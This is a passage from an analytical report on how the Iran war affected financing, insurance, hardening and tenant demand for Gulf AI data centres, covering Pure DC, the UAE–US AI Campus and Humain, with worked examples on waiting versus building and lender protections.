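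Pure does not appear to have announced an end to the pause. In May it raised $2.7 billion and said it was "particularly focused" on expanding in the Middle East, but $2.15 billion of that was secured on its campuses in Dublin and Amsterdam (Pure DC, 2026). The other $550 million was a general company facility. In July it borrowed €1.3 billion for a campus in Seinäjoki, Finland (Pure DC, 2026). In November it announced $780 million for its European and Middle Eastern business, with room to borrow another $1.1 billion (Pure DC, 2026). Some of the general funding could reach the Gulf, but the site-specific loans from May and July were all for Europe.

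Pure could keep growing in Finland while it did nothing new in the Gulf. The first phase of the Finnish project is 110 megawatts, slightly more than Yas Island and the initial Riyadh design combined. A tenant had leased all of it, and five banks committed the money in six weeks.

### Insurance, supplies and customers

Ars Technica blamed "uninsurable war damage" in the subheading of its report on the pause, according to a copy in PulseAugur's *Big Tech pauses Middle East data center projects after drone attacks*. It isn't clear that Wojtaszek himself gave insurance as his reason. Delayed supplies and nervous customers could also stop a project, and better insurance would not solve either problem.

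War cover was scarce enough to stop a bank from lending. Pure expects to spend at least €1.5 billion on its 110 megawatts in Finland, or about €14 million per megawatt. At that rate, the 28 megawatts that Yas Island could add to its first building would cost about €380 million. The $100 million limit available in April would have covered at most about a quarter of that. Before the war, a very good site could get a limit of $3 billion, several times the cost of the addition.

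Supply delays are a weaker explanation for the pause. The Next Web describes a worldwide shortage of chips and memory, but Pure went ahead in Finland during the same shortage. Shipping was a problem specific to the Gulf, because cargo for Abu Dhabi normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which was still closed nearly three months into the war. But Riyadh can receive equipment through Red Sea ports, so the closure does not explain why Pure paused across the whole Middle East.

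Customers matter more to Pure than to a company that runs its own servers. Pure buys land, builds data centers and leases them to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon (Tech.eu, 2026). In an AI data center, the tenant's chips can cost more than the landlord's building. If a tenant put $1 billion of chips into a $500 million building and a drone destroyed everything, the tenant would lose twice as much as Pure, and Pure's insurance would pay the tenant nothing. The tenant might therefore refuse to install the chips even if Pure had all the insurance it wanted.

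Wojtaszek said in the April announcement that "digital demand remains unchanged". That may be true of cloud users in the Gulf, but cloud companies can serve many of them from data centers elsewhere. Google and Microsoft declined to comment to CNBC, and Amazon pointed to remarks by Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, about the company's "excitement about investing long term in that region".

By early September there was some evidence that customers were still coming. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Amazon would make up to 50 megawatts available in Saudi Arabia by 2028 and that Microsoft would open its Saudi region in November. Fifty megawatts is less than half of Pure's first phase in Finland, and the 2028 date gives Amazon time to see how the war develops. Khazna, a developer backed by the Emirati technology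 group G42, said it had seen no slowdown in customer demand, though a developer looking for tenants would be unlikely to report one.

A lender needs a tenant, whose rent repays the loan, and insurance, which protects the building that earns the rent. Pure aims to put "as little capital as possible at risk before a project becomes financeable", according to Morgan's summary of a conversation with its finance chief, Mike Schwartz (*CFO interview*, 2026). In April, a Gulf building that lacked either a tenant or enough war cover would not have been financeable, so a larger insurance limit alone would probably not have restarted Pure's spending.

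### Why waiting can be worth more than building

A developer may sensibly postpone a building it expects to be profitable. Suppose a data center costs $500 million to build. It will be worth $800 million if the region calms down and tenants compete for space, but only $300 million if the war drags on and tenants stay away. The developer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and expects to know within a year which will happen.

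If it builds now, its average profit is

$$0.5(\$800\text{m}) + 0.5(\$300\text{m}) - \$500\text{m} = \$50\text{m}.$$

If it waits a year, it builds only if the region has calmed down. It then makes $300 million half the time and nothing the other half. Because the profit comes a year later, the developer discounts it by 10%:

$$\frac{0.5(\$300\text{m}) + 0.5(\$0)}{1.1} \approx \$136\text{m}.$$

Building now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth $86 million more because it avoids the $200 million loss in the bad outcome. Spending $20 million on permits and designs to keep the site ready would still leave the developer $66 million ahead, so a company has good reason to collect approvals during a pause.

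A developer with full war cover would still want to wait, because in the bad outcome the building is intact but short of tenants, and a policy against war damage does not cover the lost rent.

The length of the war matters less than whether the developer expects to learn something by waiting. If next year will be just as uncertain as this one, waiting only delays a $50 million profit by a year, which reduces its present value to $45 million. But waiting pays in this example if there is more than a 5% chance that the year will settle the question, even if the developer would still build after a year that didn't settle it.

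Pure has gained little certainty since April, because the June ceasefire soon collapsed and the war was still unresolved in December. But a developer that waited avoided having a half-built data center in range of the July attacks.

The strongest reason not to wait is competition. Suppose a rival opens first and signs the best tenants, so that the late developer's building is worth only $600 million even in a calm region. Waiting is then worth about $45 million, slightly less than building now. Construction times make this a real danger. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) estimates that the shell of a very large data center takes roughly 18 to 24 months to build, so a developer that started in April 2026 could finish between October 2027 and April 2028. One that waited a year could not finish before October 2028. An investor who expects the war to end by late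 2027 might therefore build now, although the unfinished site would be exposed during the war.

State funds may have no reason to wait. If a Gulf government thinks the data center above is worth another $250 million to its country whatever happens, the building is worth more than it costs in both outcomes, so no news would change the government's decision.

### Investors who went ahead

Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data center operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred. He said some foreign investors were "going ahead almost as intensely as before", while others preferred to wait and see.

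The difference between local and foreign investors makes sense, because foreigners have more alternatives. Pure could send its staff and lenders to Finland, whereas a Saudi developer's land, contacts and political support are mostly in Saudi Arabia. DataVolt, for example, was trying to speed up a $1 billion data center in Neom, the planned city on the Red Sea, according to *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026). Both that report and Pichelli's remarks date from early September, before drones and missiles hit Saudi airports, so they may overstate how confident Saudi investors were by the end of the year.

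An investor's home country is also a poor guide to where it invests. Al-Monitor's *'The Donald of Dubai'* (2026) described Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, as putting billions of dollars into data centers. His enthusiasm for the business is weak evidence about the Gulf, because in January 2025 he pledged at least $20 billion for data centers in the United States.

The largest foreign commitment was Brookfield's $20 billion partnership with Qatar's state fund, which Ma says Brookfield confirmed a week after the strikes on Amazon. The partners had announced it in December 2025, before the war, and it also covered projects outside Qatar. A total like that is normally a plan for several years of spending, so Brookfield could confirm the partnership in March and still decide on each building later, much as Pure did with its approvals.

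Brookfield, which continued in Qatar, has also owned most of Pure's owner, Oaktree, since 2019, so the two cases don't clearly show two investors disagreeing about the war. The terms of the projects probably explain more of the difference. In Qatar, Brookfield had the host government's fund as a partner to share any loss, and that government has its own reasons to protect the buildings and find customers for them. Pure announced no such partner for Yas Island.

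Some investors saw the war as a chance to buy. One large private equity group told Fattah and colleagues that it was looking for Gulf data centers to buy now and sell later at higher prices. They did not name the group or report a purchase. The plan is consistent with Pure's caution, because a buyer can ask for a discount that is mostly unavailable to a builder. The war does not make concrete or transformers cheaper, and walls or server protection against attack can add 5% to 7% to a data center's cost, according to a security company that sells such protection.

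Suppose the owner of a finished building like the one above is anxious to leave and accepts $400 million for it. The buyer gains $400 million if the region calms down and loses $100 million if it doesn't, for an average profit of $150 million, which is more than the $136 million a developer gets by waiting. The buyer has to act before the uncertainty clears, because once the region is calm, the owner would ask for $800 million. It is unknown whether any Gulf owner was selling at such a low price.

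Other evidence suggests that private investors slowed down rather than left. Mark Richards, a partner at the law firm BCLP, told CNBC that decisions were "taking longer", while Tara Davies of the American investment firm KKR called the business "a game that lasts decades". PwC (2026) counted about 105 private equity deals in the Middle East, apparently for the first half of the year, and described this as an easing. Deals by corporate buyers held steady at 167. Those figures cover every industry, so they don't show how data centers fared.

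Oaktree was looking for a new investor in Pure. In October 2025 it planned to sell 20% to 40% of the company at a valuation of £4 billion to £5 billion (roughly $5.5 billion to $6.9 billion), according to *Oaktree Capital Management Seeks to Raise £800 Million* (Driver, 2025). Nine days after the strikes on Amazon, Bloomberg's *Oaktree’s Data Center Firm Wants to Triple Capacity With AI Boom* (2026) reported that Pure was starting a "serial" fundraising effort. By mid-November Oaktree might have been seeking a valuation of about $8 billion, and the final bidders included Saudi Telecom and Singapore's state fund GIC, according to Eastmoney's *GIC、沙特电信据悉竞购数据中心开发商Pure DC股权* (2026).

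The valuation could have risen even if investors were still worried about the Gulf, because Pure had added a large, fully leased project in Finland and the two figures may differ in how they account for Pure's debt. Saudi Telecom's interest is more relevant because it would probably have more reason than Oaktree to want the Riyadh data center built, although a minority shareholder could not order Pure to build it. Binding offers were due in late November, and any bidder could still drop out.

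### The $153 billion pipeline and the tax threat

Investors still had many projects to decide on. On 23 November, MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) put the region's pipeline of data center projects at $153 billion, about three times Peiser's estimate of all the war policies in force in the region in April. A pipeline usually includes projects that no one has started or financed, so the figure is better evidence of plans than of spending.

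MEED also reported a tax risk to those projects, because President Trump had warned companies that they could be taxed for building abroad. War insurance would not cover the tax, and political risk insurance probably would not either, since it mainly covers acts by the host government and the US government would impose this tax.

Fear of drones gives a developer a reason to prefer Finland to Abu Dhabi, but an American tax on building abroad could make Texas more attractive than either. The tax would matter most for data centers that depend on American tenants, such as one built for Microsoft, which could lose its customer. A data center in Riyadh that serves Saudi ministries might be unaffected. Ma told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies and clear American regulation, the largest Gulf projects risked becoming "high-tech real estate with empty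 servers".

Even the threat of a tax can delay a project. Suppose developers expect the tax to cut the value of the imaginary building in a calm region from $800 million to $700 million. Building now then breaks even on average, but waiting is still worth about $91 million. A new tax would normally need Congress's approval and may never pass. The Trump administration has also helped the Gulf this year by making it easier for some companies in the UAE, including G42, to buy advanced chips. But a private developer that had been waiting for the war to end now had a second reason to wait, which a ceasefire with Iran would not remove.

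## The Abu Dhabi AI campus

While Pure DC held back new spending on Yas Island, work continued elsewhere in Abu Dhabi on the UAE–US AI Campus, which is planned to be about 100 times as large. The campus would have a capacity of five gigawatts if completed. The two countries' presidents attended the unveiling in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt is named Stargate UAE after Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that builds AI data centers in the United States.

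G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Khazna, G42's data center company, constructs the buildings, and OpenAI is due to use the first gigawatt. G42 probably owns the chips as well, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a profile of the site by the research group Epoch AI. If so, G42 would lose both the building and its contents in a fire. OpenAI would lose computing power but little property, so its risk is much smaller than that of a tenant that puts its own chips in one of Pure's buildings.

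Epoch AI estimates a cost of $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts and $37.9 billion for the whole gigawatt, apparently including the chips. Reuters gives $30 billion for the gigawatt. At Epoch AI's figure, all five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion. But *From Oil to AI*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that before the war G42 was still in "deep discussions" with other American cloud companies about the remaining four gigawatts, so most of that total was never a firm commitment.

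### The Iranian threats

On 3 April 2026, five weeks into the war, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the IRGC published a video showing the campus on satellite imagery. Its on-screen message read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). The location had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. The base's air defences may help protect the campus, but a missile aimed at the base could miss and hit a data center.

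Zolfaghari made the threat conditional on the United States carrying out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. In late November, Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top national security official, similarly told CNN that Iran could target data centers American companies were building in the region if Trump resumed military action (Stephen N R, 2026, *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*). Iran does not appear to have hit the campus so far.

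An insurer has little basis for pricing such a threat, because the chance of a strike depends heavily on what the White House decides to bomb. The UAE government can at least lobby the White House, and runs the country's air defences. Sheikh Tahnoun is the national security adviser and also controls G42, so he has far more influence over the danger to his buildings than an ordinary landlord would.

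### Two finished buildings

In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, expected the first 200 megawatts to be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. When the war began, the builders took extra measures to protect the workers and kept building, people familiar with the matter told Fattah and colleagues. By early September Khazna was promising the 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter.

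Khazna has since finished the two buildings that will house this capacity, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December. The buildings were only then entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. During commissioning, engineers test the power and cooling before customers rely on them, which can take months at a large site. Khazna had finished the buildings as promised, but it was unclear whether the 200 megawatts would be running by the end of the year.

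A delay of about one quarter is small for a construction site that Iran had threatened by name, and the war may not explain all of it. According to Epoch AI, Khazna's 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman was more than a year late. Its new due date was December 2026, so Khazna must have missed the original date before the fighting started.

The other 800 megawatts of the first gigawatt will probably be ready later than Epoch AI expected. Its median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, which assumes that work on eight more buildings would start over several months from about December 2025 and that each would take about 18 months. Khazna was still mobilising for the next phase in December 2026. If that phase consists of the same eight buildings and work starts early in 2027, Khazna is unlikely to finish them before the middle of 2028.

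The Stargate name has largely disappeared, and Fattah and colleagues heard that the campus had stopped using it for the first phase. OpenAI had already pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the brand from newer projects, so the change probably had more to do with OpenAI's plans than with Iran. A new name would do little to hide the site from Iran, which has published satellite images of it, and "UAE–US AI Campus" still shows the American connection. OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making "good progress" in the UAE, so the name change doesn't mean the campus has lost it as a tenant.

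### How a state owner absorbs a loss

Neither G42 nor Khazna appears to have disclosed what war insurance it holds. If they bought it after the strikes, it can't be much compared with what they could lose. The $100 million limit that Peiser described in April would cover 1.3% of Epoch AI's figure of $7.6 billion for the first two buildings. The rest of the risk falls on G42, and probably on the state funds that would be expected to support it.

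Going without insurance can be cheaper on average for an owner that could survive the loss. If insurers offered to cover the full $7.6 billion at 5%, the premium would be $380 million a year. If they spent 40% of that on expenses, they would expect to pay the remaining $228 million in claims. An owner that kept the risk would save an average of $152 million a year, but it would lose $7.6 billion in the worst year.

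Few private developers could take that risk. Ma puts the combined assets of the major state funds in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE at close to $6 trillion, and losing both buildings would cost 0.13% of that. Insurance Insider estimates that political violence insurers worldwide have lost $2 billion to $3 billion in the whole war, less than half of what losing the two buildings would cost. The Gulf's funds can bear the destruction of a large data center more easily than the insurance market that normally covers it.

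The comparison overstates what Abu Dhabi can spend, since Saudi and Qatari funds have no reason to pay for its buildings. Fighting that damages a data center also cuts the state's oil exports and raises its defence spending at the same time. Soliman (2026), one of the most confident defenders of the Gulf states' AI projects, accepts in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that the war has tightened their finances. Investments abroad reduce the strain, because a drone strike on Abu Dhabi has little effect on share prices in New York.

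The state can also carry the risk by accepting a lower return. If the two buildings earned 12% a year on $7.6 billion in peacetime, their annual profit would be $912 million. Subtracting average war losses of $228 million leaves $684 million, or 9%. A private investor who needs 12% would have to charge tenants more or build somewhere else. A government might accept 9% because it also wants an AI industry that will outlast its oil. G42 has not published its target return, so outsiders can't tell how much return, if any, it is giving up.

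The war hadn't left the funds short of cash. The five biggest spenders among the Gulf's state funds put almost $26 billion into deals in March, April and May, a faster pace than over the previous five years, Semafor reported. At Epoch AI's prices, that would pay for about two-thirds of a gigawatt, but the total covers all their deals, not just those in AI or the Gulf. In July MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investor, raised $49 billion for one of the largest AI funds ever, enough for about 1.3 gigawatts. MGX can spend it abroad, and had recently increased its investment in a Paris data center, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). These totals therefore don't show how much the investors were willing to spend within range of Iranian missiles.

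### Hardening the halls and spreading them out

Insurance can pay for a new data center, but each building takes about 18 months to build. During that time, OpenAI or an Emirati ministry would need to find computing power elsewhere. So even a state that can afford to replace a building has good reason to protect it.

On 11 September Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the UAE was quietly revising the campus. Four of them said the project, originally planned as one site of about 26 square kilometres, would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some of the centers underground and building those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and would probably add blast-resistant concrete and more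 backup power and cooling. The first phase would stay where it was, with some extra protection.

Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to final, or how it would affect costs and timing. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and the project's specifics were under "continuous review". This reply is compatible with the report, since the first phase was going ahead and the rest could easily move after a review.

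Integrated Security Systems, a vendor of ballistic and blast-proof panels, estimates that walls or server protection add 5% to 7% to a data center's cost. The company has an interest in making protection sound affordable, and its estimate does not cover tunnels or interceptors.

Whether 6% is good value depends on how much damage the walls prevent. The number of years before they pay for themselves, ignoring interest, is

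$$\frac{h}{p \times d \times f},$$

where *h* is the cost of hardening as a share of the site's value, *p* the yearly chance of a damaging strike, *d* the average damage as a share of the site's value, and *f* the fraction of that damage that hardening prevents. With a 5% chance of a strike, average damage of 30% and walls that prevent 40% of it, the answer is

$$\frac{0.06}{0.05 \times 0.3 \times 0.4} = 10\text{ years}.$$

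Ten years is a long payback period when chips go out of date much sooner. But the vendor's percentage may apply only to the building. Pure's Finnish project costs about €14 million per megawatt without the tenants' servers, which suggests that the building accounts for roughly 40% of Epoch AI's $38 million per megawatt. If so, hardening would cost 2.4% of the site's total value and pay for itself in four years. An owner paying a 5% annual war premium on the whole site would spend 6% of its value in about 14 months, though the insurer would also pay for damage from strikes that got past the walls.

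Walls and panels work best against fragments. They might have reduced the damage at the Amazon building in Bahrain that a drone narrowly missed, or at Pure's building on Yas Island, which shrapnel hit. A perimeter wall can't stop a drone that dives onto the roof, and panels around the servers are unlikely to survive a direct hit from a ballistic missile. Even an undamaged hall has to shut down if a strike takes out its transformers or cooling equipment, which usually stand outside or on the roof.

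Underground halls protect the chips from much heavier weapons, but they still need power lines, entrances and a way to get rid of heat, all of which an attacker can reach. Most of the UAE is flat desert, and the mountains that Reuters mentions are in the north and northeast, far from the present site. That may be why officials were considering mountain halls only for the most sensitive data.

Interceptors can stop a drone before it reaches any of this. According to figures that Soliman cites, Iran launched 5,208 drones up to 6 May, of which 253 hit something, and 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 did. He treats the others as intercepted, though some may simply have crashed, and concludes that defending data centers is "eminently feasible". About 5% of the drones still got through. If 20 drones attack one campus and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that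 at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A dedicated air-defence battery that halved the 5% would reduce this to 40%. That is a big improvement for an owner who can tolerate some damage, but it would do little to reassure a tenant whose service depends on a single building. Jamming helps only against drones that rely on outside signals to navigate.

Spreading the project out reduces the risk of losing all of it at once. Suppose ten buildings worth $3.8 billion each stand on one site, with a 5% chance every year that an attack destroys them all. The average yearly loss is $1.9 billion. If the owner moves them to ten sites, each with its own 5% chance of destruction, the average loss is still $1.9 billion, but losing everything in one year becomes extremely unlikely as long as the attacks are independent.

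Iran damaged Amazon buildings in two countries on the same day, so it has already shown that it can hit sites that are far apart. Dispersing the campus across ten sites would force Iran to use more missiles and would protect against a single lucky shot, but it would not stop an attacker determined to hit every site. Ten sites would also need ten sets of interceptors to be as well defended as one campus, so the UAE's plans for dispersal and air defence compete for the same money.

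It would also do little for insurance. Even if each of the ten sites could get its own $100 million policy, together they would have $1 billion of cover for $38 billion of property. Insurers would probably offer less, since all ten sites would add to their total exposure in the UAE.

### Whether foreign tenants will come

Ma and Soliman argued that the war would not stop projects like this one, because states were paying for them. In his April column, Ma compared Gulf data centers to essential national infrastructure, which a government does not abandon because the region has become more dangerous, and called the foundation of the Gulf's AI plans "remarkably fireproof". Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, wrote in May that only state funds would pay $30 billion to $50 billion for a single gigawatt. He argued that these funds are not looking for a quick sale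 and would not withdraw because a missile got through.

Soliman supports this with historical examples. Taiwan built its semiconductor industry under the threat of a Chinese invasion, South Korea launched an industrial push after the United States signalled a partial troop withdrawal, and Ukraine expanded its defence technology under Russian bombardment. Combs reports in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that Soliman also told a panel in June that Ukraine had doubled its data center capacity during the war.

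These examples are good evidence that a threatened state will keep investing, and Khazna's two finished buildings support the same conclusion. The examples are weaker evidence that foreign customers will stay. Ukraine's army needed weapons regardless of what foreign investors thought of the country. Taiwan kept its foreign customers, but China wasn't bombing its factories, and few other companies could make the same chips, whereas OpenAI can train a model in Texas instead of Abu Dhabi.

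Ma himself raised this objection in September when he warned about empty servers, and he expected Western cloud companies to hedge by spreading their data centers around the world. This is more a change of emphasis than of mind. Even if a state fund ensures that a building goes up, Microsoft could still decline to lease it.

Soliman replies that in many of these agreements the Gulf states supply the capital, which greatly reduces what the American companies have at risk. OpenAI's position in Abu Dhabi fits that description if G42 owns the chips as well as the halls. He also points to the Gulf's proximity to South Asia. A request from there takes about 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach a Gulf data center and return, compared with 150 to 200 for the American east coast. That is an advantage for an AI service that has to respond quickly, although a data center in Mumbai would be even closer to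 Indian users and further from Iran.

His remark in June that any business in the Gulf "has priced that risk in" is harder to accept, because the twentyfold rise in the price of war cover after the strikes shows that insurers, at least, had not. Soliman also concedes in his May article that projects that make no financial sense will not get built, whatever their strategic purpose. If that is right, even patient owners will eventually have to find tenants for the halls.

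The later gigawatts are at greater risk of lacking tenants than the first. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE's one gigawatt will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. If OpenAI left, the Emirati state could fill some of the space. But if one gigawatt is enough for the whole country, the other four depend on customers elsewhere. According to Just Security, the UAE's AI minister has described the programme as a measured expansion that does not build "blindly" ahead of demand. So if few tenants come, the later halls are more likely to stay unbuilt than to stand empty.

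Abu Dhabi's investments could also help it find tenants. Fattah and colleagues note that state-backed funds in the region are significant shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it harder for the American companies to withdraw. MGX's investment in a Paris data center anchored by the French AI company Mistral suggests that Abu Dhabi is hedging slightly, although in May the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said of American technology that "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying".

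### The July export rule

Even with tenants, G42 needed American permission to buy the most advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved enough Nvidia processors for about 100 megawatts in the UAE, which would fill half the capacity of the two finished buildings. By July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42, according to Just Security.

On 14 July the department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, an export category that includes traditional American allies in Europe and Asia. The change benefits G42, though sources differ on how far it goes. An article in Just Security concludes that state-backed Emirati companies can now buy millions of AI chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. Fattah and colleagues describe a narrower change that frees certain companies from asking permission for each purchase.

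The rule gives the campus support that state money could not. It provides much of the clear American regulation that Ma wanted, and it lets G42 offer tenants a hall full of chips instead of an empty one. It also increases the loss that a single Iranian missile could cause. If the building is about 40% of the total cost, a hall with its chips installed is worth two and a half times as much as an empty one.

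Just Security criticises the rule for encouraging companies to build critical infrastructure within easy range of Iranian drones, and for making it easier for China to use American chips through Emirati data centers. The article also notes that Sheikh Tahnoun had put about $500 million into a cryptocurrency company set up by the families of Trump and Witkoff, the envoy who gave the warning in Miami. A later administration could reverse the decision, and a company considering a 15-year lease has to allow for several changes of president.

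Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, with American investors owning most of it. That might make the chip supply more secure, but it would weaken Ma's and Soliman's argument that a patient state will absorb the losses. The new shareholders would probably want insurance or a higher return for owning a site that Iran has threatened to destroy.

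## Humain's fundraising and protection for lenders

In early September 2026, Fattah and colleagues reported that Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centers in the kingdom. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the country's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025 to develop AI models and the data centers that run them.

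The $2.5 billion would go into a new fund run by BSF Capital, an investment bank in Riyadh, according to Middle East AI News (2026). The fund could raise debt and equity, and would help pay for 250 megawatts of capacity. Nexithon Technologies' blog post *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts Humain's construction contract for 250 megawatts at more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion), so the fund would be about enough to pay for the buildings. With chips, the same capacity would cost about $9.5 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Abu Dhabi.

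BSF Capital could not approach investors until the Saudi market regulator approved the fund. People familiar with the plan expected that to take two to three months, so approval might have come only in November or early December. Humain does not appear to have named any investors or announced that the fund has closed, but given that timetable, the lack of news is little evidence of how investors saw the war.

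The money that did arrive came from companies and funds the Saudi state controls. At the start of November the oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain and agreed to put in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. PIF kept the other 51%. A week later the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, signed two loans to Humain worth up to $667 million.

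The dates of Humain's deals don't fit well with the idea that the war scared off private investors and the state filled the gap. Infra had agreed to a non-binding framework for up to $1.2 billion in January, before the war, according to Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026). Aramco's purchase was large enough that the companies may have been negotiating it for months. Humain had also sought foreign investment before the war. In October 2025 AirTrunk, a data center company owned by Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, agreed to build with Humain in Saudi Arabia, with an initial investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh's Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

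Humain had reasons unrelated to the drone strikes to want outside investors. In *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026), Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal says PIF had told its companies to "reduce their draw on the sovereign". Soliman told Hancock that foreign shareholders could also help Humain get American chips, because Saudi Arabia lacked the export status that the UAE received in July.

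Humain will need more money from lenders than from shareholders. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia needs up to $42 billion for data centers by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, if developers deliver about half of the capacity they have announced. Maccioni of Reuters reported that Humain hired Goldman Sachs in May to advise on a financing package of at least 20 billion riyals ($5.3 billion). The package was for two gigawatts, which would cost about $76 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, so it could only be a first instalment.

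If those lenders all demanded war insurance, the market could not supply enough of it. At the limit of $100 million per data center that Peiser described in April, Saudi developers would need 320 sites to insure $32 billion of debt.

### Tenants who committed after the strikes

Lenders also look at who will rent the space. Amazon said around the end of August that its promised Saudi capacity, up to 50 megawatts by 2028, would be in an "AI Zone" with Humain and would include its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. Iran had hit Amazon's buildings in Bahrain only weeks before the announcement.

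Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) announced the plan in November 2025, before the war, with up to 150,000 AI chips for an AI Zone in Riyadh. If each chip needs 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, all 150,000 would use 150 to 225 megawatts. The 50 megawatts would then run about a fifth to a third of them. Amazon may have scaled the project back, or it may only have set a date for the first part. It also doesn't say in its statement that it will pay rent on all 50 megawatts for a fixed number of years, which a bank would want to know.

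Humain announced another 84 megawatts in October, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The announcement came two weeks after reports that drones and missiles had hit Saudi airports, so it is better evidence of confidence than anything from the summer. But the customer could be Amazon, and Humain may then have announced the same 50 megawatts twice.

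Nebius, an AI cloud company, may take up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea. Humain and the developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 megawatts there by 1 September, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). If Amazon, the unnamed customer and Nebius are three separate tenants and all take their full amounts, they will fill 150 megawatts, or 5% of the three gigawatts Humain wants by 2030.

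Microsoft's commitment mostly repeated an earlier promise. In early February, before the war, Microsoft (2026) said that customers could use its new Saudi cloud region from the fourth quarter. On 31 August Microsoft (2026) narrowed this to November. But Microsoft's list of regions still marked it "coming soon" on 28 November, according to *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), an Arabic-language post by آيفينيكس, a software company with Gulf clients. The post notes that such lists often change only on the day a region opens, so this does not prove a delay, but there is also no good evidence that the region opened on time.

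Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain, about 50 kilometres from Dammam, but Microsoft kept to the date it had set before the war for a cloud region in Dammam. In September, Microsoft also planned to spend at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030, according to *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026). These plans don't necessarily help Humain's lenders, because Humain earns rent from a Microsoft region only if it is the landlord.

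### How a project lender protects itself

Suppose a Saudi developer uses project finance for a $1 billion data center, with $700 million from a bank and $300 million from shareholders. The bank asks for several kinds of protection, each against a different way of losing its money.

The loan agreement requires the borrower to insure the building, and usually lists the policies, the minimum limits and the credit ratings that insurers must have. A borrower who lets a policy lapse is in default. Many lenders want the full $1 billion insured, but a bank that wants to protect only the money it lent could accept $700 million.

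The bank takes a claim on the insurance policy so that the insurer pays into an account the bank controls, and the borrower can't spend the payout on something else. After a large loss, the bank can usually choose between repaying the loan and rebuilding. In the Gulf it may also want a direct claim on the reinsurance, because a local insurer often passes most of the risk to reinsurers in London. Without that claim, a $100 million payout could depend on whether a small insurer in Riyadh survives a war in which its other customers are also claiming.

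A long lease protects the bank against the risk that the building will stand empty. If a creditworthy company promises to pay rent for 15 years, the bank can lend against that rent. *Saudi Arabia's data centre expansion*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the main tenants often shape a project's financing, including the lender's "step-in rights". These rights let the lender take over a project when the borrower fails, so that the tenant stays and keeps paying.

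But leases commonly let the tenant stop paying if the building is destroyed, so even a 15-year lease from Amazon would be worth little after a direct hit unless Amazon had agreed to pay whatever happened.

Under a state guarantee, the government pays the bank if the borrower misses a payment for any reason, including because the building is empty or destroyed. Humain's state ownership might reassure its lenders, but it is not a guarantee, because shareholders usually don't have to pay a company's debts when it defaults. Humain and Infra have not disclosed what secures Infra's loans, so Nexithon Technologies goes too far in calling Aramco's balance sheet "the collateral" for them.

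### When the required war cover does not exist

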